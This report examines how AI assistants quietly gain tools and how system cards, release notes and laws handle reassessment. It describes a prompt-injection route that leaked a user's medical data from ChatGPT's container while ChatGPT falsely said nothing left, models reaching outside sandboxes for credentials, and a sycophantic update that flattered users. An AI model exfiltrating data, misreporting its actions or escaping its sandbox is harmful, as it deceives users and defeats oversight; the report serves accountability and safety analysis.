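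The terminal limits, the disabled memory and the automatic pause are all settings. OpenAI described them as arrangements for the launch and wrote of each that it "may revisit this in the future". If OpenAI loosened the terminal limits, for example, the agent would gain an ability and also lose a safeguard, and the July 2025 tests would have covered a more restricted product than the one in use.

### A container with a way out

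A tool's documented limits can also be wrong. OpenAI says the container where ChatGPT runs code cannot make outbound network requests. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that data could still leave it by a hidden route. Ordinary attempts to reach the internet failed in Check Point's tests, so a user who tried to open a web page from the container would have concluded that OpenAI's description was right.

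An attack began with one malicious prompt. The victim might copy it from a website that offered it as a productivity tip, or open a custom GPT that contained it. From then on, the attacker could receive what the victim typed, text from uploaded files, and the model's summaries and conclusions. The route worked in both directions, so the attacker could also run commands in the container. The results of those commands bypassed the checks that apply to a normal conversation.

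Check Point demonstrated the leak with a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name and described symptoms to the GPT. ChatGPT gave its assessment, and Check Point's server received both the assessment and the patient's identity. The user saw no warning or request for approval. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not and that the file was in a secure internal location.

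ChatGPT's denial was wrong, but it fits Check Point's explanation of why the safeguards failed. When a custom GPT sends data to an outside service normally, ChatGPT shows the user the destination and asks for permission. The model worked on the false assumption that nothing could leave the container, so it did not treat the leak as a transfer that needed permission. The model's safeguard therefore depended on the container being isolated.

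Check Point's account describes demonstrations and reports no attacks on real users. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and OpenAI finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point does not say when the flaw began. The flaw may have existed long before the upgrade Willison described in January, and Check Point does not connect the two.

A tool that seems harmless on its own can make a weakness elsewhere in the system more serious, because the damage from a leak depends on what else the assistant can reach. Check Point's finding involved an uploaded file. The list of tools that ChatGPT gave Willison in January also included read-only access to Gmail, and a mailbox holds far more private information than one file.

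Anthropic found a related problem while preparing tests for its models. A model with an unrestricted tool for fetching web pages could use public web services to run its own code outside the sandbox. For its run of Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic therefore limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. ChatGPT's download tool has a similar rule. In both cases, the safety of the sandbox depends partly on how a different tool is restricted, and a provider could change that restriction without changing the sandbox.

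### When the earlier tests still apply

Developers can reply that they tested the model with more tools and freedom than the product gives it. OpenAI, for example, tested ChatGPT agent's hacking ability on more than 100 security puzzles and two simulated networks. The model could run commands freely in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with software for breaking into computers, while the product's own terminal was much more restricted. The agent performed about as well as o3 and stayed below the High threshold for cybersecurity. A model that fails with a full set of attack tools is unlikely to succeed once its provider adds an ordinary shell to the product.

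Even these tests were weaker than the product in one respect. The product could browse the web, but OpenAI reported results without browsing so that the model could not look up solutions. A test covers a later tool only if it gives the model something at least as useful for the dangerous task in question, and access to a powerful shell does not make up for the lack of web search.

Anthropic's biological tests of Mythos 5.1 also went beyond what the public can use, because experts generally worked with an earlier helpful-only version that had web search and research tools. The version a company tests may also be more capable than the one it releases. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the independent evaluator METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model. Such results overstate what the public product can do, which is the right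 direction to err in a safety assessment.

Some safety ratings allow for better tools by definition. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity because of what it can do "with the right tools and access". Connecting a new shell to ChatGPT does not make that rating out of date, because the rating was not based on ChatGPT's current tools.

This is a good answer to the worry that a tool will reveal an unexpected ability, but a weaker answer to worries about safeguards. Once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, its case for releasing the model depends on refusals, monitors and access limits, which must also work with the new tool. OpenAI's monitors for ChatGPT agent read calls to external tools. If OpenAI connected a tool whose traffic the monitors did not read, the protection would have a gap, even if the earlier tests of the model had been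 demanding.

A sandbox also limits what can go wrong. Commands in an isolated container can't delete files on the user's computer, and the container disappears after a while. Willison tried to make ChatGPT's download tool send private data out and failed. Newer models may also be less likely to reach outside the sandbox. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

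But a sandbox protects only against some harms. It keeps programs away from other computers, but not from the user's files inside the container. It also does not restrict information. If running code helps the model design something dangerous, the design reaches the user in an ordinary reply, and the monitors have to stop it there. A sandbox can also have a hole that its owner's documentation does not mention, as Check Point found.

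### What a system card has to state

Outsiders can check the developers' reply only if the system card contains the necessary details. At a minimum, a developer would have to state:

- which version of the model the testers used, and which products run it
- which tools the model had in each test of dangerous abilities, including its network access and whether it could install software
- which safeguards were on, and which kinds of tool traffic the monitors read
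- which tools the product has at launch, and what later additions the conclusions are meant to cover
- how the testers tried to get data out of the sandbox, in enough outline to show which routes they considered

Developers already provide some of this. In a system card for an August 2026 update, OpenAI distinguishes the new versions of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT from the July versions that remained in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Anthropic notes throughout its card whether a result comes from Mythos 5.1, which shows the model's underlying ability, or from Fable 5.1, which has the safeguards used in the public version.

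Anthropic describes the tools less consistently. It names the container, libraries and cropping function used in the chart test, but refers to "research tools" in the biological tests by human experts, where the detail matters more. Readers can't tell from that phrase whether the experts' version of the assistant could install a protein-design program, so they also can't tell whether the result would still hold for an assistant that gained package installation later.

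Abraham and Bucknall also point out that some of the dangerous-capability scores in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the result isn't the score of any single version that customers can use, so an outsider can't repeat the test on the public model and expect the same number. If the card also gave the released version's score, outsiders would have a number to check their own results against.

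A full reassessment for every new tool would be excessive, since it can take weeks and involve dozens of outside experts. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a change in tool access should trigger a logged disclosure, with a full re-evaluation only if abilities or refusals shift by more than a set amount. For an upgrade like the one in ChatGPT, the disclosure might need only a few lines on whether the tests of GPT-5.2 had already included a shell and package installation, and whether the monitors read the commands the model runs.

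## What do companies publish when an assistant changes?

OpenAI left the container upgrade out of ChatGPT's release notes, although it adds to those notes several times a week and often records changes that few users would notice. Whether outsiders learn of a new ability depends on which changes a provider chooses to write down, and where. Providers use five main kinds of document:

| Document | Main readers | What it usually covers | What it usually omits |
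|---|---|---|---|
| Release notes | Users | New features, their dates and who gets them | Changes the provider regards as internal |
| Developer changelog | Programmers who build on the model | New models, prices and functions | What the provider's own chatbot is running |
| System card | Safety researchers and regulators | Tests from before a launch | Later updates and added tools |
| Help article | People using one feature | How the feature works now, and its limits | When the feature changed |
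| Published system prompt | Anyone interested | The provider's standing instructions to the model | Filters, routing and often tool descriptions |

No provider designed these documents to form a complete list of what its assistant can do, so someone who wants to know whether an assistant can install software may have to search all five.

### Release notes

OpenAI's ChatGPT notes for August and September 2026 record that the Android sidebar listed up to eight recent conversations and that some users would see a Snake game while waiting for an image. The same notes cover very large changes, such as the always-on agents called dots, which were one of 16 items dated 29 September. OpenAI stated which model runs them, which adult subscribers would get them first, and that Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK would have to wait. A month later it added that some American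 users could text their dot, and named the outside company that carries the messages.

OpenAI also records some changes to permissions. On 25 August it announced that ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, could act on some websites that require a login. It explained that the model never sees the password and that the agent asks before making a payment. On 14 September OpenAI changed a default so that ChatGPT can use newly connected health data without asking each time. It said it made the change because more than 70% of people using the health feature had already chosen this setting, and it told users where to change it. So OpenAI can document a sensitive ability well when it treats the change as news for users.

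OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) are separate from its ChatGPT release notes, and neither set is complete. The launch of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 appears only in the ChatGPT notes, while the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 appears only in the model notes.

A company may also mention an ability in an entry about something else. In June 2026 OpenAI extended Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that makes it harder for attackers to steal data through prompt injection, to all logged-in users. In that entry, OpenAI listed "file downloads" among the network abilities that the setting restricts. The phrase may refer to the download tool that Willison had found more than four months earlier, but OpenAI did not explain there what ChatGPT can download or since when.

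Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for the Claude apps are shorter, and the entries vary in quality. One from July 2026 is a good model for recording a new tool. It records that Claude can now send email, manage calendar events and edit files through its Microsoft 365 connection, that reading and searching work as before, and that access to Teams remains read-only. It also lists the two approvals an organisation needs. The entry of 9 September 2025 on file creation is much less informative. It lists spreadsheets, slide decks, documents and PDFs, but omits the container and the code that Claude runs to make them.

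The date of a release note also does not establish when the first user had a feature. Anthropic's notes give 29 September 2025 as the date Pro subscribers got file creation, but Willison found the switch on his Pro account 20 days earlier.

Anthropic's release notes from August 2025 to September 2026 list new models and features but no change in the behaviour of an existing model. Anthropic may have made few such changes, since its current model identifiers refer to fixed versions. But it could still alter Claude's behaviour through the system prompt, and readers of the notes would not learn of it.

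### System cards and help articles

Companies normally publish a system card with a launch. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it publishes its safety testing this way "for big new launches". If a provider added the tools of ChatGPT agent one at a time, its usual practice might never call for a card.

The AI Agent Index is a survey of what developers disclose about AI agents. Only four agents in the latest edition have their own system card, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. They are ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

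Companies sometimes publish the documents late or not at all, even for a major new model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, a summary of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Google was so late with its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

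Help articles can be more useful than release notes for finding out about tools. Anthropic's help article on file creation listed the sites that Claude's container could reach, but its release note did not. Providers edit help articles in place, so a reader sees only the current claims and usually can't tell whether a sentence is a day or a year old. An auditor who wants the history needs saved copies. When current documentation was insufficient or had changed, Abraham and Bucknall used Internet Archive copies from one, three, six and twelve months before their scoring date.

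### Published system prompts

Since August 2024, Anthropic has published the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps. These prompts contain instructions on matters such as tone and sensitive requests. The Claude 4 prompt it published in May 2025 left out the descriptions of tools such as web search. An outsider comparing two published prompts could therefore find a new instruction about flattery but miss the addition of a new tool, such as a command shell.

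xAI, the company behind the Grok assistant, began publishing prompts after a failure. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and put its prompts on GitHub, where anyone can see each revision. It had blamed an employee's unapproved change for an earlier incident too, in February, when users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

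The prompt that xAI published for Grok 3 briefly listed abilities such as searching the web and analysing uploaded files, but left out the full definitions that a model needs to call a tool. The list would be enough to alert a reader to a new ability, provided that xAI kept it complete.

A second failure came in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages shortly after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders could find that instruction on GitHub and see xAI remove it. But xAI later attributed the episode to an update, live for 16 hours, to other code that supplied Grok with instructions. A published prompt is useful evidence only if it includes everything the provider's software adds before the model answers.

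### The Silent Updates Scorecard

These examples come from a few companies. Abraham and Bucknall made a wider comparison, scoring nine companies that offer their own models to developers and seven hosts that run models, often from several companies, for paying customers. The hosts were AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

The scorecard has 29 questions for the nine providers. They cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the developer service, retirement of old models, links between safety tests and versions, reproducible output, and outside monitoring. Most answers earn one point or none, but some can earn more, so the maximum is 37. Hosts answer four separate questions.

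One person scored the providers using public documents and ordinary developer access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, justified the scores. Where every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers looked for a counterexample. These checks make outright mistakes less likely, but the co-author did not score the providers independently, so a second rater might have judged borderline cases differently. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of a practice, though the company may still follow it internally.

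| Provider | Points | Share of the points available to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5% |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% |

The mean score is 16.4 points. OpenAI has the most points, but Cohere has a slightly higher share of the points available to it because the two chatbot questions do not apply to it. Meta scored low partly because access to its developer service was restricted during the study.

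Eight of the nine providers keep a changelog, and most of them record new models and prices there. Only three or four providers record changes in how an existing model behaves; Abraham and Bucknall give the number as four in their text but three in the score beside it. Two providers flag changes that affect safety, such as a shift in what the model refuses.

Seven of the nine companies run a comparable chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated model snapshot the chatbot uses. A family name such as "GPT-5" earned no credit because the provider can serve different versions under it. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog, so someone who reads the other companies' changelogs may learn nothing about the assistants the public uses.

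A provider can also replace a model repeatedly without changing its name. DeepSeek has offered developers a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and over 19 months it used that name for ten documented releases. DeepSeek published these changes, but if a provider does not, customers may notice only that their software behaves differently.

Among the hosts, six met three of the four criteria and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it runs each model, and precision can affect the answers. Hosts can also differ in the software around the model. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own developer service does not, so two customers using the same GPT-5 model can have different requests refused.

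#### Tracing GPT-5 to its safety tests

Seven of the nine providers publish numerical results from safety tests, but none gives outsiders a way to trace a model's response back to the tests of the version that produced it. The paper uses GPT-5 as an example because OpenAI documented it unusually well. An auditor who tried to connect the pieces would proceed roughly like this:

1. The auditor opens OpenAI's 40-page system card and finds safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main".
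2. The auditor then turns to OpenAI's developer service, which offers a dated snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07".
3. The card does not connect that snapshot to either name, so the auditor cannot tell which scores, if any, apply to it.
4. The auditor looks for the content policy that governed the tested version. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service and are not tied to a model version.

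The auditor could repeat the tests, although OpenAI's terms restrict some kinds of benchmarking. The results would apply only to the developer snapshot, and ChatGPT may run a different version with its own system prompt and filters.

Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. It stated in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. Customers can request that snapshot by a fixed name, but they still have to trust Anthropic that the name refers to the model it tested.

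#### What a high score means

None of the 29 questions covers whether a provider lists its assistant's tools or records new ones. The questions on chatbots are about model versions and changes in behaviour, so a new package installer could easily leave a provider's score unchanged, and OpenAI could lead the table without documenting the container upgrade. By contrast, rules for retiring old models can earn 12 of the 37 points, because three of the questions about them require a number of days and are worth up to three points each.

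The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies in 15 areas, including the data they acquire for training, access to the model and monitoring after release. Stanford HAI reports that, of the six companies the index has scored every year, AI21 came first in 2025 and OpenAI second to last. On the Silent Updates Scorecard, OpenAI is first and AI21 is eighth. Meta came last in both comparisons. The rankings can differ because a company may disclose a lot about how it built a model but little about how it later changes the product, or the reverse.

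### OpenAI's promise to explain subtle updates

OpenAI has made a public commitment that outsiders can check against its notes. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the effect and began restoring the earlier model the next day.

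OpenAI disclosed part of the update. Its model notes for 25 April listed better decisions about when to save memories, improved problem-solving and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. The notes omitted the new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI later suspected of making the model too agreeable. OpenAI could not have warned users about the sycophancy itself because it had not recognised the problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the other tests looked good, and the company released it.

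On 2 May OpenAI admitted that its notes had lacked detail. It promised to communicate proactively about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates. Its record since then is mixed:

| Change | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Instructions that help GPT-4o call the image tool | A one-sentence entry on 12 May 2025 |
| A new version of o4-mini, meant to improve the length of answers | An entry on 6 June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew the version |
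| An upgrade to the voice feature | An entry on 7 June 2025, with known limitations |
| Less thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking from 10 January 2026 | An entry on 4 February 2026 |
| New personality instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant | An entry on 22 January 2026 |
| Changes to how GPT-5.5 Instant gives advice | A detailed entry on 24 June 2026 |

Only a month after the promise, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini that it had deployed less than a week earlier without an entry in the model notes. It did so because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in flagged content. If the tools had detected nothing, users might never have learned of the change from these notes.

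The change in thinking time lasted longer. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at two settings. By mistake, it also reduced reasoning time at the Extended setting, which users choose for hard questions. It recorded these reductions 25 days later, when it restored the Extended setting. A user who noticed weaker answers in January would have seen the same model name and found no explanation in the notes.

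OpenAI has kept the promise better for changes of tone and style. It now regularly writes a paragraph or more about updates to its Instant models, whereas in September 2024 it announced a new version of GPT-4o in two sentences. It has been worse at keeping the part about limitations. None of its 2026 entries on updates to existing Instant models describes known limitations, although one warns that canvas, a writing and coding panel, will no longer work with the model.

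OpenAI's promise was about "the models in ChatGPT", so it did not clearly cover tools. But in the same post, OpenAI wrote that it would try to communicate subtle changes that meaningfully alter how people interact with ChatGPT. Package installation and file downloads fit that description.

### Why changes go unrecorded

OpenAI has given some reasons for publishing few details about model changes. In August 2024 it opened an entry about GPT-4o with the joke "Bug fixes and performance improvements", then said that measuring and describing small differences in a model's behaviour was still a research problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* mentioned this explanation when the GPT-4o update of April 2025 again came with few details. Changes to a retrained model are hard to describe because it may answer millions of questions slightly differently.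 This difficulty does not apply to a new tool such as a package installer, because the engineers who connect it know what they have added and can describe it in a sentence.

OpenAI said it did not announce the sycophantic update because it had expected the effect to be subtle. A provider that announces only important changes has to judge their importance in advance, and will sometimes misjudge it. The reduction in Extended thinking time, by contrast, was unintentional.

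Experiments are another source of unrecorded changes. OpenAI tests a promising model on a small number of users before launch and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. It has also attributed changes in thinking time to "ongoing experiments". OpenAI has not said that it keeps such tests quiet on purpose, but announcing one could affect how people rate the model. A staged rollout has a similar effect for a short time, because some accounts have an ability that others lack and no single description of the assistant's abilities is true for everyone.

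The remaining explanations are conjecture. Security is a plausible reason to withhold details such as the addresses of internal servers or the exact rules of a filter, but a weak reason to conceal that an ability exists. ChatGPT described its download tool when Willison asked, so an attacker could have learned of it the same way.

Competition could explain why providers hide parts of their system prompts, which rivals can copy at no cost, but it usually gives providers a reason to advertise new abilities. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist stricter disclosure rules because the rules would raise costs, expose companies to more audits and make it harder to change a product quickly. The companies themselves have not given these reasons.

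Ordinary delay may explain much of the rest. A launch has a date, an announcement and people assigned to write it, while an engineer can change a container's settings without any of these. This would fit Willison's view that OpenAI had simply not kept its notes up to date. It would also explain why OpenAI listed a Snake game, which was part of a launch, but not package installation.

Publishing every change might not help users, because few would read about each adjustment to a filter or server, and the important entries would be hard to find among the trivial ones. OpenAI's 16 items for 29 September already have this problem. A provider could instead keep a short list of the assistant's current tools, with the date each was added, separate from its product news.

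## When must a change be disclosed or assessed again?

No law required OpenAI to list the container upgrade in its release notes. But laws in the European Union and California, and soon in New York, require developers of the most powerful models to publish or file documents about them. Several developers have also promised in their safety policies to reassess a model when certain things change.

One test of how far these rules cover tools is a case in which a large developer gives its assistant shell access and the ability to install packages, without changing the model's weights or version name and without announcing the change.

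| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does the test case trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to keep model documentation current | Enforceable | Arguably |
| EU Code of Practice, update of the safety report | A voluntary way to comply with EU law | Arguably, with the strongest wording on tools |
| California's SB 53, transparency report | Enforceable | Arguably, but probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act, transparency report | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Arguably, but probably not |
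| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Not law | Apparently not, though some provisions could reach the consequences |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | Enforceable in California against large developers | Arguably, depending on the company |

None of these rules clearly requires the developer to tell the public about the shell.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. Its rules on modifying a system after release mainly concern uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A general chatbot normally falls outside these rules, so the relevant duties are those that apply to its underlying model.

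Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. Companies that sign the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commit to "drawing up and keeping up-to-date model documentation" to meet Article 53 of the Act. For the most powerful models, the documentation must also explain, where applicable, how the software components fit together. If a developer added a shell to a system documented without one, it would arguably have to correct the documentation. But the documentation is for regulators who request it and businesses that build on the model, so chatbot users would not see the correction.

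Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful models, must also evaluate them and reduce their risks. The Act doesn't list the changes that require a new evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall note that the Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold for a substantial modification, but it is measured in computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning. It therefore offers little guidance on changes that involve no training, such as connecting a shell.

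The Code of Practice comes closer to the test case. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025), signatories must write a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and update it if a change materially undermines that explanation. The chapter's examples of such a change include access to additional tools. The chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", but it also asks signatories to consider the software into which a model may be integrated.

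The test case therefore depends on whether the shell is a *material* change. If the developer's original tests already gave the model a shell and outside packages, the explanation may still hold and the report can stay as it is. If the explanation relied on the assistant being unable to run outside software, the developer should update the report. Signatories must finish the new assessment before releasing a deliberate change to the model, although a developer could argue that a tool changes the product, not the model. Signatories must also renew the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, so a tool missed at first could appear in a later report. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

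These duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026, by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so the duties applied to it when Willison reported the container upgrade in January, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

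The Code is optional, and a provider may show compliance in another way. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it accepted the commitment on Model Reports but not the Code's version of the documentation duty.

### California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

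The law does not define "substantially modified", but some of its wording suggests that the legislators had training in mind. When a developer adds up the computing power used to develop a model, it must include the power used for any "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". It is also hard to call a model a new version if its weights have not changed.

Other wording in the law supports a broader reading. It defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which could describe a whole assistant. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". A developer that assesses catastrophic risk therefore can't ignore tools. But a duty to consider tools in an assessment doesn't imply a duty to publish a new report each time one appears,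 and the narrower reading of "substantially modified" seems more natural.

California already had broader wording in an older law. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, summarizes that law as covering any "substantial modification to a generative artificial intelligence system or service". A new shell fits "system or service" much better than "model". But the older law only requires developers to document their training data, which a new shell does not change.

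SB 53 leaves companies much of the decision about which changes require disclosure. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework that describes how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". One company could count new tools, while another could count only retraining. Either choice binds the company, because failing to comply with its own framework can cost it up to $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can bring the case.

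Even if the shell counted as a substantial modification, the developer might leave it out of the resulting report. The report must include the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers don't have to list tools, and they may redact material to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, though they generally have to describe and justify what they removed.

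SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer that says nothing about a shell has made no statement, but it would be in a weaker position if it continued to cite the lack of outside software as a reason the risk was low. The law protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents when they report a violation to the Attorney General, so an engineer in that role could report that the company skipped a reassessment required by its framework.

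SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The available clues suggest that OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's container in December 2025, just before the law applied.

Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the phrase "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" without defining it. Unlike California's law, it requires large developers to describe their procedures "in detail", raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation, and requires large developers to file a statement with a new state office. They must renew the statement after a material change in the information, but that information concerns the company's owners and contact people, so the renewal requirement does not help with the test case.

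New York could settle more easily than California whether a tool can make a model "substantially modified". Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the state's new office in the Department of Financial Services will have power to make rules, which it could use to answer this question. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review three definitions every year, but "substantially modified" is not one of them.

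Both laws leave out a common version of the test case, in which a start-up adds a shell to an assistant running on someone else's model, because the start-up is not a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) makes this point about New York's law, and California's law defines "frontier developer" the same way.

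### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals for federal rules were before Congress in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a shared structure: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a government power to block dangerous models. They differ in who does the checking and when:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, based on work by independent verification organisations.
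- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent verification organisations, but it contains no binding federal safety standards.

The checks in MONITOR and SAFE AI come before a model's release or deployment. In the test case the model is already out, so on this description the developer would not need a new approval for the shell. But the definitions of "model" and "deployment" could change the answer. If a court or regulator treated an assistant with new tools as a new deployment, the developer would need another check.

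Parts of the SAFE AI draft could apply even without a new check. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an assistant used its new shell to damage someone else's computer, the owner would presumably not have to show that the shell was a substantial modification. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit might include gains from tools, depending on how the office measured capabilities. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office announced the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

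Earlier versions of the FRONTIER Act relied more on repeated inspection. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft required companies to disclose risks before releasing a new model. The draft also required an independent audit every six months, with full access to the company's records, staff and systems. The July bill included "ongoing assessments", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An auditor who returns twice a year can find an unannounced shell, however the law defines a modified model. Whether auditors could do the same under the revised bill depends on how much its verification organisations may inspect after a launch.

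The July bill would also have replaced frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office, as cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so the state rules would remain relevant even if one of the proposals passed.

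The federal government is also acting without a new statute. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors could examine changes made after release if their terms of work allow it.

### The developers' own frameworks

SB 53 makes a large developer's framework enforceable, so the framework's wording now matters more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the law took effect, and each company takes a different approach to reassessment.

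The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to covering the test case. It applies to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, including significant new features, if they mean that the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. A shell with package installation is arguably a significant feature, but OpenAI could answer that it had already tested the model with a shell, so the earlier reports still apply. OpenAI did fully assess ChatGPT agent, but that product came with a new model as well as new tools, so it doesn't show how OpenAI treats a tool added to an existing model.

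The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a new comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable, measured as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Giving the assistant a shell could count towards the six months but would not trigger a new assessment by itself. The third version, from February 2026, relies mainly on risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. A report can cover tools added since the last one, but the assistant may have been using those tools for months by then.

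Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. An assistant that becomes able to install software has a meaningful new capability in the ordinary sense. But Google could argue that the model itself has no new capability, since its weights are the same.

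All three policies therefore leave the decision to the company's judgement, and companies can revise their own policies. SB 53 limits this freedom a little by requiring large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If a company removed new features from its list of triggers, outsiders could at least see the change.

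### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing phrases such as "substantial modification" with three triggers, each with its own consequence. They offer only illustrative numerical thresholds.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a dangerous ability that was absent before | Carry out a full re-evaluation |
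| Drift | A large enough change in responses to a big, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to tools, system prompts, filters, document retrieval, routing, computing budget or tokenizer | Log a disclosure within a fixed period |

The component trigger clearly covers the shell, because "tool access" is on the list. It requires no measurement, because an engineer knows that the tool is new on the day it goes live. Package installation is slightly less certain, because a provider can enable it through the container's network permissions, which the proposal does not mention. Counting those permissions as tool access would be sensible, and a regulator who adopted the trigger should name them.

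Drift is a poor test for this case. The prompts might ask the assistant to summarise a text or return an answer in a fixed format, and gaining access to a shell would change few of those answers. Researchers would also probably send the prompts through the developer service, which may lack the consumer assistant's new tools. The results could therefore stay the same even if ChatGPT's abilities had changed considerably.

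The capability trigger depends on what the provider tests. If it runs the benchmarks on the model alone, the scores can't change beyond random variation, since the weights are the same. If it runs them on the assistant with its new tools, the change may be very large, as with the container and cropping tool that doubled Fable 5.1's score on charts. The tests therefore have to use the product's tools. They should also compare the assistant with the last version that had a full evaluation, because a comparison with last month's version would miss a series of small additions that each stay below the threshold but together go well beyond it.

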